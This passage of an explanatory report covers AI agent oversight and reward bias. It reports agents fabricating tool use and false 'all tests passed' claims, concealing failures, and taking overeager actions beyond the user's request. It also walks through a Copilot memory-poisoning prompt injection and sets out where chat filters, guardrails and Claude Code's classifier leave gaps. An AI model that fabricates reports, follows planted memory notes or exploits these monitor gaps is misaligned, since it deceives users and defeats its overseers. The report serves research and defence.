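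The rate of fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably underestimates, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

The software that ran the models caused many of the false reports. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the software accepted the answer without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 main-test runs in which a commercial model used no tool. Qwen2.5-14B used tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The models are also old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. They do show that a small design decision can produce many false reports.

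The usual ways of scoring agents can hide the problem. A simple text comparison marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram also checked the tool calls and the values, 5.6% were correct.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that conceal their failures when tools break or files are inaccessible. For example, an agent may say that a download succeeded and supply a file it made up. A user who checks only whether the file exists would wrongly conclude that the download had worked.

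Gurram also tested a simple *runtime monitor*, a program that checks an agent's work as it happens. The monitor withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of all tasks with wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Withholding answers at random would have achieved most of that. If a program discards a third of the answers without looking at them, about a third of the wrong ones disappear too:

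55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

The monitor's judgement therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 23 points, and even this advantage disappeared under the stricter scoring. The monitor withheld an answer on 186 tasks. GPT-4o-mini got 100 of these wrong in a separate run without the monitor, but a random 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Earlier versions of the paper presented the monitor as a success, and Gurram withdrew that claim.

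The monitor also can't catch some of the most important errors. If an agent never calls a tool, the monitor has no result to compare with its answer. If the agent looks up Manchester's weather instead of London's, the call succeeds and every number in the answer matches a real result. In tests with wrong but valid details like this, the monitor's error rule fired in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% of runs without them. The monitor also withheld some harmless answers because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

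A better monitor would compare each call's details with the user's request and flag any answer that reports a tool result when the log contains no call. Neither check requires the monitor to understand much of the answer.

### Condensed reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers have reason to shorten this text because it can be long and because OpenAI advises against showing users the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models. Users may then see only a line or two while they wait. They rely on these lines to judge whether the model understood the request, and perhaps whether to stop it.

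Public evidence about the accuracy of these summaries is thin. In SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found recorded reasoning in only 11.5% of sessions. The median length was 40 characters, which they took as a sign that the logs held summaries instead of the full text. Forty characters can fit "Checking whether the user has access" but not also a doubt about whether the assistant should look at the file at all, or a decision to go ahead anyway, like the one Claude made about the four credentials in the GAP benchmark.

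A user who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning can't compare it with the original. The developer can if it keeps the full reasoning, but outsiders can't know how often it makes the comparison. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions internal signs of concealment during some rule-breaking actions, even when the written reasoning didn't reveal it. An accurate summary of that reasoning would have missed those cases too. Monitors that read the raw text avoid losing information to summarizing, but they would also miss concealment that the text doesn't reveal.

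For now, it seems sensible to treat condensed reasoning as a progress indicator. Users can read it to notice when the model has misunderstood the task, but it is poor evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

### How a memory note becomes an instruction

Some assistants save notes about a user and give them to the model in later conversations. A note might record that the user is vegetarian or works in accounting. Nobody normally compares the note with the conversation or web page it came from.

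This creates an opening for an attacker, as Varonis showed with Microsoft's Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three connected flaws. Two of them let a link start a request automatically and send private data out through a page fetch, much as in the leaks described earlier. The third affected Copilot's memory, and worked like this:

1. The user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained a prompt injection.
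2. Copilot saved the note that the injection asked for and gave the user a normal-looking summary.
3. In later conversations, Copilot received the note as part of what it knew about the user.

After the second step, the attacker no longer needed the web page. The note began as a stranger's text, which a cautious system might treat as untrusted, but was now part of the user's settings. In one demonstration, a planted note led Copilot to describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. A user who got this answer weeks later would have had little reason to connect it with an article they had asked Copilot to summarise.

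The note did not expire, and it remained after the user changed passwords, signed out or re-enrolled a device, the usual responses to a break-in. The only visible record was in Copilot's memory settings, and Varonis suspects that many users don't know those settings exist.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fixes on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and says Microsoft made the repair on its own servers without disclosing how. Varonis found no evidence of real attacks. A repair of this kind can prevent new notes without removing old ones, and the United Nations University says the only reliable way to clear the old ones is to review and reset the memory by hand.

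Microsoft reports numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button whose link also tells the assistant to remember a company as a good choice. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks the assistant which cloud provider to use.

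A note can mislead a later session even when no attacker is involved. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, a project had six pending tasks and an agent added four. The agent reported a total of 14, and the wrong number ended up in a file that tracked the project's state. The user happened to ask how six had become 14, so the agent recounted and corrected the file. If the user hadn't asked, the next agent to open the file would probably have accepted the figure, because agents that resume a long job often have only such records to rely on.

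Assistants could reduce both problems by storing each note with its source. The model could then treat a note from a web page as information rather than as an instruction, although it might still follow the note. Asking users to approve every note would give them more direct control, but it would add another prompt for them to click through.

### Whether overseers could do without summaries

A busy manager usually can't read everything an agent does. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the terminal text was about four times as long as the agent's reports, and a model that read all of it still missed a quarter of the answers. A person supervising several agents needs some kind of summary.

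Supervisors have three practical alternatives to trusting a summary written only by the agent.

| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | How often an agent's reports are wrong | Errors in the reports nobody checks |
| Reports generated from logs | Missing actions and failed commands | Whether an action achieved its purpose |
| Links from claims to evidence | Claims with weak or irrelevant support | Problems the agent never mentions |

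Spot checks take the least work. If 37% of reports contain a bad claim, a developer who carefully checks ten random reports has a 1 − 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 99% chance of finding at least one. That is a quick way to learn that an agent is unreliable, but it misses most of the individual errors. Checking ten reports out of a hundred would leave about 33 of the 37 bad ones undetected. Spot checks also work poorly for rare problems. If a fault occurs in 1% of reports, ten checks have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Developers can improve on random selection by always checking the claims they rely on when deciding whether to merge code or release it to customers.

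Ordinary software logs each tool call as it happens. From this log, a short program could list the files an agent changed, the commands that failed and the tests it ran. Such a list would expose many invented actions. In one SWE-chat session, for example, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through test files.

The log is much less helpful for claims about outcomes, which made up 32% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted. In the case of the old service, it would show a genuine health check, and a developer would still have to notice which version was checked. If a model turns the full record into a readable report, it must again choose what to leave out. When Xu and colleagues tried this without making the reports longer, readers' scores rose by only about 8 points.

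Links from claims to evidence work better for checking reported outcomes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then told the user that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. A report that linked to the test and named its conditions would have shown that nobody had tried the real program yet. Xu and colleagues found that readers scored 19 points higher with added evidence than with a bare mention. But they knew the correct answers when they selected the evidence, so an agent's ordinary report would probably help readers less.

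A link can also make a weak claim look well supported. One agent reported "All clean" after a code checker printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That output was real, but it showed only that the check had run. A later check found an error. A hurried reader might see the link and not open it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention user studies in which an interface for finding errors increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

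Software can do some of this reading. The procedure in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* starts by collecting an agent's claims about what it did and what works, then looks for errors and failures in the log that the agent's summary leaves out. Yang and colleagues built a similar checker, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims they had identified, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model caught only 60% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. Their figures imply that the test contained about 480 such claims.

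For most coding work, a list generated from the log seems the best place to start, because it takes little effort and does not depend on the agent's honesty. Links are worth adding for the few claims that decide whether to accept the work, and an automatic checker can point a reviewer to the doubtful ones. Using the checker to train agents is riskier, because Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector instead of reporting accurately.

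## How formatting and charts affect human and automated judges

Readers judge an answer partly by how it looks. Headings and bold type can make a reply seem more careful than the same words in plain paragraphs, and a tidy chart can make a wrong number look reliable. These impressions can also affect how models are trained and ranked, because developers use people's judgements for both. Developers often use other models as judges too.

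### How a taste for lists becomes a reward

Training on raters' choices between replies usually relies on a *reward model*, a second model that the developer trains on many thousands of comparisons to score replies. The developer then adjusts the original model to write replies that score higher.

To train the reward model, developers usually assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

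P(A chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An output has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, and about a 73% chance if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Raters usually record which answer they chose but not why. Suppose they choose answers with lists slightly more often, perhaps because lists are easier to scan or look thorough. The reward model can then predict their choices better by giving every list a small bonus, even when the list doesn't help the reader. The model being trained can then raise its score by adding bullet points, which is much easier than finding a better answer.

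Researchers can look for such a bonus with pairs of answers that differ only in formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. A judge with no preference would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. ArmoRM, a reward model, chose bold type 98% of the time but was almost neutral about lists. These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is, because even a tiny bonus can decide every pair when the two answers have the same content.

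Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the source of such preferences in the training data of several popular reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. On matched pairs, the models in the study chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. The gap doesn't measure how much training exaggerated people's preference, because the answers in the training data also differed in content.

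Very little biased data is enough to make a reward model prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues started with up to 71,600 comparisons, removed those with the formatting they were studying, and trained a reward model that chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other did not. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of biased pairs for bold type raised the rate of choosing bold answers from 57.5% to 88%.

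The bias then grew when the researchers used four reward models to train a version of Llama 3 that already tended to use bold type and lists. All four resulting models used them even more, including the one trained with the reward model whose training data had no added bias. The increase was larger with training methods in which the model keeps writing new answers and receiving scores for them, since it has more chances to find what raises its score.

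### Attempts to remove the bonus

Zhang and colleagues tried deleting every comparison that contained a list or bold type, but this removed 57% of their data and produced a worse reward model. They had more success training the reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, then ignoring the formatting score. This cut its preference for bold type from 89% to 54.5% with little effect on its other abilities. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used a similar set-up and also brought the rates close to 50%.

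A neutral reward model may still produce a worse assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The same training without the penalty caused neither problem. According to the researchers, once longer answers no longer raised the model's score, it relied more on sounding confident to raise it.

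They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere. A developer has to train a model with the repaired reward and then check its answers for other changes, such as overconfidence or flattery. None of the 30 published repair efforts they reviewed reported enough evidence of this kind. Their language-model experiment gives developers a good reason to check, but it used one small model and one reward model, so it can't establish how often repairs move the problem elsewhere.

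### AI judges

Developers often ask a language model to compare answers because human raters are slow and expensive. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models in this role. In some pairs, the two answers had the same content, but only one used markdown, the plain-text marks that produce headings, lists and bold type. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no overall preference.

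| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

For every judge except Llama, formatting had a larger effect than length. The order in which the judges saw the answers had almost no effect, although order effects were a well-known problem in earlier models.

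Soumik argues that the preference for markdown is a bias because people share it less strongly. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. That comparison is too small to settle the question, because with 60 human judgements the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points and the true human rate could be close to 70%. Models released since then may also behave differently.

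Formatting and length are more worrying when judges give them more weight than accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges noticeably better at assessing facts, but it did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings.

### Style control as a regression

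Longer answers with more formatting can also raise a model's place in public chatbot rankings based on user votes. In an *arena*, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operator calculates each model's strength from the votes, using the same formula that reward models use.

*Style control* tries to estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena added style to the calculation:

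log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each style difference compares the two answers on a feature such as length, in units of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between answers). The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together from all the votes. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. LMSYS's coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type.

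Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, and A's answers are always one unit higher on all four measures.

| Step | Log-odds | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as counted | ln(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.405 | 60% |
| After adjusting for length | 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156 | 54% |
| After also adjusting for lists, headings and bold type | 0.156 − 0.074 = 0.082 | 52% |

Most of A's lead disappears, although the votes are the same and nobody has checked whether A's answers are correct. In LMSYS's real ranking, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

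*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had earlier made a similar adjustment for length to an AI judge's scores, which then agreed better with Chatbot Arena. This was encouraging, but arena votes also favour long answers, so they are an imperfect standard.

### What later arenas found

Later work extended style control to other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji and emotional tone, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking while Claude 3.7 rose. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens (pieces of text, often short words) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured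 difference could explain the pattern.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed recent analysis, uses 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. In an even match, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The figure fell to 11% when the analysis also adjusted for length and language, because long answers tend to contain more bold type. That adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

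They then checked whether adjusted rankings measure ability better, by comparing them with tests that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also gave slightly lower correlations with six other tests, although all of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings. That seems right, because the adjustments change what a ranking measures and nobody has shown that they make it a better measure of ability.

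### When a preference for formatting is reasonable

Some of the preference for formatting is probably justified. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking, and a patient may find the dose faster if it is in bold. If better models also format their answers better, style control removes credit for part of what makes them better.

Some evidence supports this view. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge 100 matched pairs for each of five features. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs about structure, the lowest rate of the five, compared with more than half of pairs about jargon or vagueness. In the French arena, bold type was clearly associated with more votes in summaries and advice, but not in translations, where it has little purpose. The researchers sorted the tasks by keyword, so this is only a rough pattern.

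Other results suggest that users sometimes reward appearance for its own sake. In the French arena, bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one request, but only 7% higher odds after a longer conversation. Perhaps the first impression fades as people read more. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

All of these studies measured which answer people chose, but a reader can prefer an answer without understanding it better. An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by giving people the same content in different formats and then testing what they learned.

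For now, a 50% win rate on matched pairs seems the wrong target for a reward model. If people prefer the list in 70% of pairs for good reasons, a model with no preference would miss something useful. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare a model's rate with the human rate, which is a better standard. But a model could match the human rate and still score lists too highly in the wrong places, so developers also need to check whether its choices match people's on individual pairs.

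### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose an inbox received 100 messages last week and 104 this week. If the vertical axis starts at zero, the second bar is 4% taller than the first. If it starts at 96, the bars are 4 and 8 units tall, so the second is twice as tall as the first, and a manager who glances at the chart may think that traffic has doubled.

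Starting the axis above zero is a serious problem in bar charts because readers compare the lengths of the bars. It can be reasonable in a line chart or scatterplot, which may be meant to show a small change.

Models make misleading charts even when no one asks them to. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) lists a vertical axis that doesn't start at zero as a common flaw in charts of official statistics. *ChartAttack* (2026) found in a controlled study that misleading charts made by models significantly reduced readers' accuracy.

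In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people without training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars. Their 60 sessions produced 178 charts, with an average of 1.89 design flaws each. The charts had 50 truncated axes between them, 22 were unusable, and another 20 were hard to learn much from. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 on average and tried to check the data only three times. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws.

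Most of these flaws did not lead to false conclusions. Participants wrote down three to five findings per session, and 11 findings in total (roughly 4% to 6%) were factually wrong. Ten of the 11 came from flawed or cluttered charts. But a conclusion can be factually correct and still depend on a choice the reader never saw. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the average for each year in one and the total in the other.

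### Charts with the wrong numbers

Readers have even less chance of noticing when the numbers themselves are wrong. In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,482 tasks that required finding numbers in long documents, calculating new ones from them, and drawing a chart. The table shows results for business reports that averaged 218 pages. The "looks right" score is the share of appearance and layout checks that the chart passed. The number scores also run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model includes the right numbers and leaves out wrong ones.

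| Model | Produced a chart | Looks right | Source numbers | Calculated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96% | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61% | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude usually produced a chart that looked about right, but many of the numbers behind it did not match the experts' figures. The source scores probably understate the models' accuracy, because all four models scored higher on calculated numbers than on source numbers, and a model can't easily calculate the right result from the wrong figures. They may have used some figures correctly without listing them. Tang and colleagues describe both number scores as approximate.

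A reviewer can find such errors only by comparing the plotted values with the documents, which takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Whether models notice bad charts

In the study by Lee and colleagues, ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or less usable charts it made as a problem. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional, and in the other 12 it didn't mention the problem. Users who noticed a problem often couldn't get it fixed, and 11 of their 16 attempts to remove clutter failed.

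Models also have trouble with charts made by others. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) found that misleading charts fool both models and people, so a second model asked to read a chart may make the same mistake. According to *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), earlier studies found that models detect misleading features more accurately when given detailed guidance. Most users wouldn't know what guidance to give, but a developer could build it into the product.

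A simple program may detect cut axes better than a model does. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) describes a checker that applies rules to information about a chart's axes. For most charts on the web, software must recover this information from the image, which can introduce errors. An assistant that draws a chart with code already has the axis settings, so its developer could automatically check whether a bar chart starts at zero. This check would not catch a wrong number or a questionable choice between an average and a total.

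### What a person sees when approving an action

An approval box describes a tool call, much as a chart depicts data, and the user approves the action based on that description. The description can be accurate and still leave out what matters. If a coding agent writes a program to a file and asks to run it, the box may show only the file's name. To know what will happen, the user has to open the file and read the code.

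Users also have to pay attention to each permission prompt, which becomes harder as they see more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. The percentage alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts are for harmless commands and a careful user would accept nearly all of them. To measure attention, researchers need to know how users respond when a command is dangerous.

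Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a controlled study of permission approvals with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

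The study's design also shows that people can approve an action without knowing what will run. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester clicked "approve", because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen. The testers couldn't have known this, just as an ordinary user can't tell from the box alone whether its text matches the command. The fake login button in Copilot's diagram, which contained a live link, also relied on people trusting what a button appeared to do.

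The exact figure calls for some caution. Anthropic used the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have mattered little to them, and they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's data was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The low stakes do less to explain the decline over a session, since they would affect the first prompt as well as the fiftieth.

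Users seem to read some requests more carefully than others. By August, they were approving 97% of individual permission prompts in Claude Code but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or approach rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan appears less often than a permission prompt and describes the work in terms the user cares about, so asking users to approve one may be a better use of their attention than asking about fifty separate commands. However, coding agents sometimes depart from their plans once they start working.

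## What monitors and logs read

Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not any text the agent writes for people. Microsoft's filters for chat models check the user's message and the final answer, but not the tool calls in between. The complaint that oversight concentrates on the answer therefore applies to chat filters like these, but not to the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI have built for coding agents.

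### Documented monitors compared

Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, lets developers attach checks called *guardrails* to a model or an agent. OpenAI offers developers similar guardrails and runs a separate monitor over its own staff's coding agents. The last row of the table is a research method from Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at the bank Barclays. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they try to predict a tool call from the numbers inside the model before the model writes the call.

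| Monitor | What it reads | What it skips | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry guardrail on a model | The user's message and the final output | Tool calls and their results | Before the user gets the answer |
| Foundry guardrail on an agent (preview) | The same, plus tool calls and results if the developer adds those checks | Whatever the developer leaves out | Before a tool runs, after it returns, and before the answer |
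| OpenAI's tool guardrails | Calls to functions that the developer defines, and their results | Tools that OpenAI hosts; built-in computer, shell and file-patching tools | Before and after the call |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Records of coding agents' work inside the company | Customers' use | After the action |
| Claude Code's classifier | User messages and tool calls | The agent's prose, its descriptions of calls, and tool results | Before the action |
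| Internal-state probes | Activations just before a decision | The tool call itself and its result | Before the action |

### Filters on chat answers

Microsoft lists four points where a Foundry guardrail can check for risks: the user's message, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The checks on tool calls and responses, which Microsoft still labels a preview, are available only for agents, so a guardrail on a model can check only the user's message and the final output.

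In Microsoft's worked example, a developer sets an agent to screen messages and answers for violence but adds no check for tool calls. The contents of the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses then go unscanned. A stricter setting on the underlying model would not help, because the agent's guardrail completely overrides it. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's, which somebody may have written only for chat. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice has an entry for "Tool calls not being scanned", so customers presumably run into this.

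Adding the missing checks improves coverage, but the checks also have to detect the right risks. Foundry's risk categories for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence suit conversation. Its filters for prompt injection and personal information are more relevant to leaks, though the personal information filter is also a preview.

OpenAI's guardrails leave a different gap. According to OpenAI, tool guardrails apply to functions the developer has defined, but not to the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. Those built-in tools can do more damage than most custom functions. For shell commands and edits, OpenAI sensibly recommends pausing until a person or a policy approves the action. If the approver is a person, the protection depends on how carefully they read, and Claude Code users accepted 93% of their approval prompts.

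### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of *trajectories*, the records of an agent's steps, in its first five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. If each trajectory was one conversation, at most about one in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert, few enough for a small team to review by hand.

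The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with other incidents they had not reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a *false-negative rate*, the share of harmful actions that a monitor misses. Employees report only what they notice, and incidents that are obvious to people are probably easier for a monitor to flag too. OpenAI could give a better estimate of this rate by publishing how many of the deliberate tests the monitor missed, or by having people read a random sample of sessions it did not flag.

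At the time of that account, the monitor checked actions only after they ran. After an alert, someone may still be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it is too late to stop an email to an outsider. OpenAI hoped that a faster version could eventually check actions before they ran.

### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs. The company's engineering account is narrower. Anthropic explains there that many calls go ahead without the classifier:

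- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, are on a fixed allow-list.
- Claude can write and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those changes through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.
- Users can write rules that always allow particular actions.

The classifier gets the rest, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the launch of *subagents*, which are other agents that take over part of a task.

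Users' own rules could have exempted many commands from this arrangement. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. Auto mode therefore ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run and keeps the narrow ones. In late June, Anthropic added an optional setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, for organisations that don't want to rely on the narrow rules either (Anthropic, 2026).

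The classifier can reasonably skip edits inside the project if somebody reads the changes before using them. Neither the classifier nor version control protects a developer who accepts the agent's code unread. The agent could also write a harmful script in the project folder without a check, but running the script takes a shell command, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script would do. This is better than an approval box that shows only the file's name.

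Subagents make it harder to tell who authorised an action. The main agent's instructions appear in a subagent's record where a user's message would normally be, so any task would look as if the user had asked for it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the user's real request is still visible, and again on the subagent's full history of actions when the results come back. If the second check finds a problem, the main agent receives a warning along with the results.

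### Why the classifier ignores the agent's prose

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. An agent about to delete a shared folder might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the folder was certainly its own. Such a claim could be sincere but wrong. The short descriptions that agents attach to their tool calls could have the same effect, so the classifier receives only the command and its arguments.

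The classifier doesn't receive tool results because they may contain prompt injections that it could follow. In most cases it doesn't need them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier can see from the agent's call alone that passwords are going to a website the user never mentioned, and block it. A separate scan checks tool results for signs of prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent receives them.

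The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job on a shared computer, and the agent's next call cancels job "abc123". The agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found the right one, or it may have guessed. The lookup's result would show which happened, but the classifier doesn't receive it. Anthropic accepts this drawback because withholding the results helps the classifier resist injected instructions.

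Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

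This design would suit the contradictions in the GAP benchmark, since a written refusal cannot affect a classifier that never reads it. It does not help with fabricated reports of finished work. If an agent writes that all tests passed when it ran none, there is no dangerous call to block, and Anthropic removes the false sentence before the classifier reads the record.

### The classifier's error rates

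The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter decides whether to allow or block each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action for blocking, the same model reasons through the case before making the final decision.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 generated attempts at exfiltration (sending private data to an outsider without authorisation).

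| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Generated exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable by reducing the number of harmless calls stopped, from about 850 in 10,000 with the fast filter alone to about 40 with both stages. But it also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. Missed exfiltration attempts rise from 18 to 57, and missed overeager actions rise from three or four to about nine.

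At a 0.4% error rate, a session of 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Anthropic therefore has Claude look for a safer method after a block and keep working. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is there.

The 17% figure matters more than the 5.7% for everyday use because it comes from Claude's actions in real sessions. It is also much less precise, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it may leave out the actions that are hardest to spot.

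In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but allowed the action because it mistook something else for the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to have the code's shared history overwritten. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

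Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who read every command carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Later tests of auto mode

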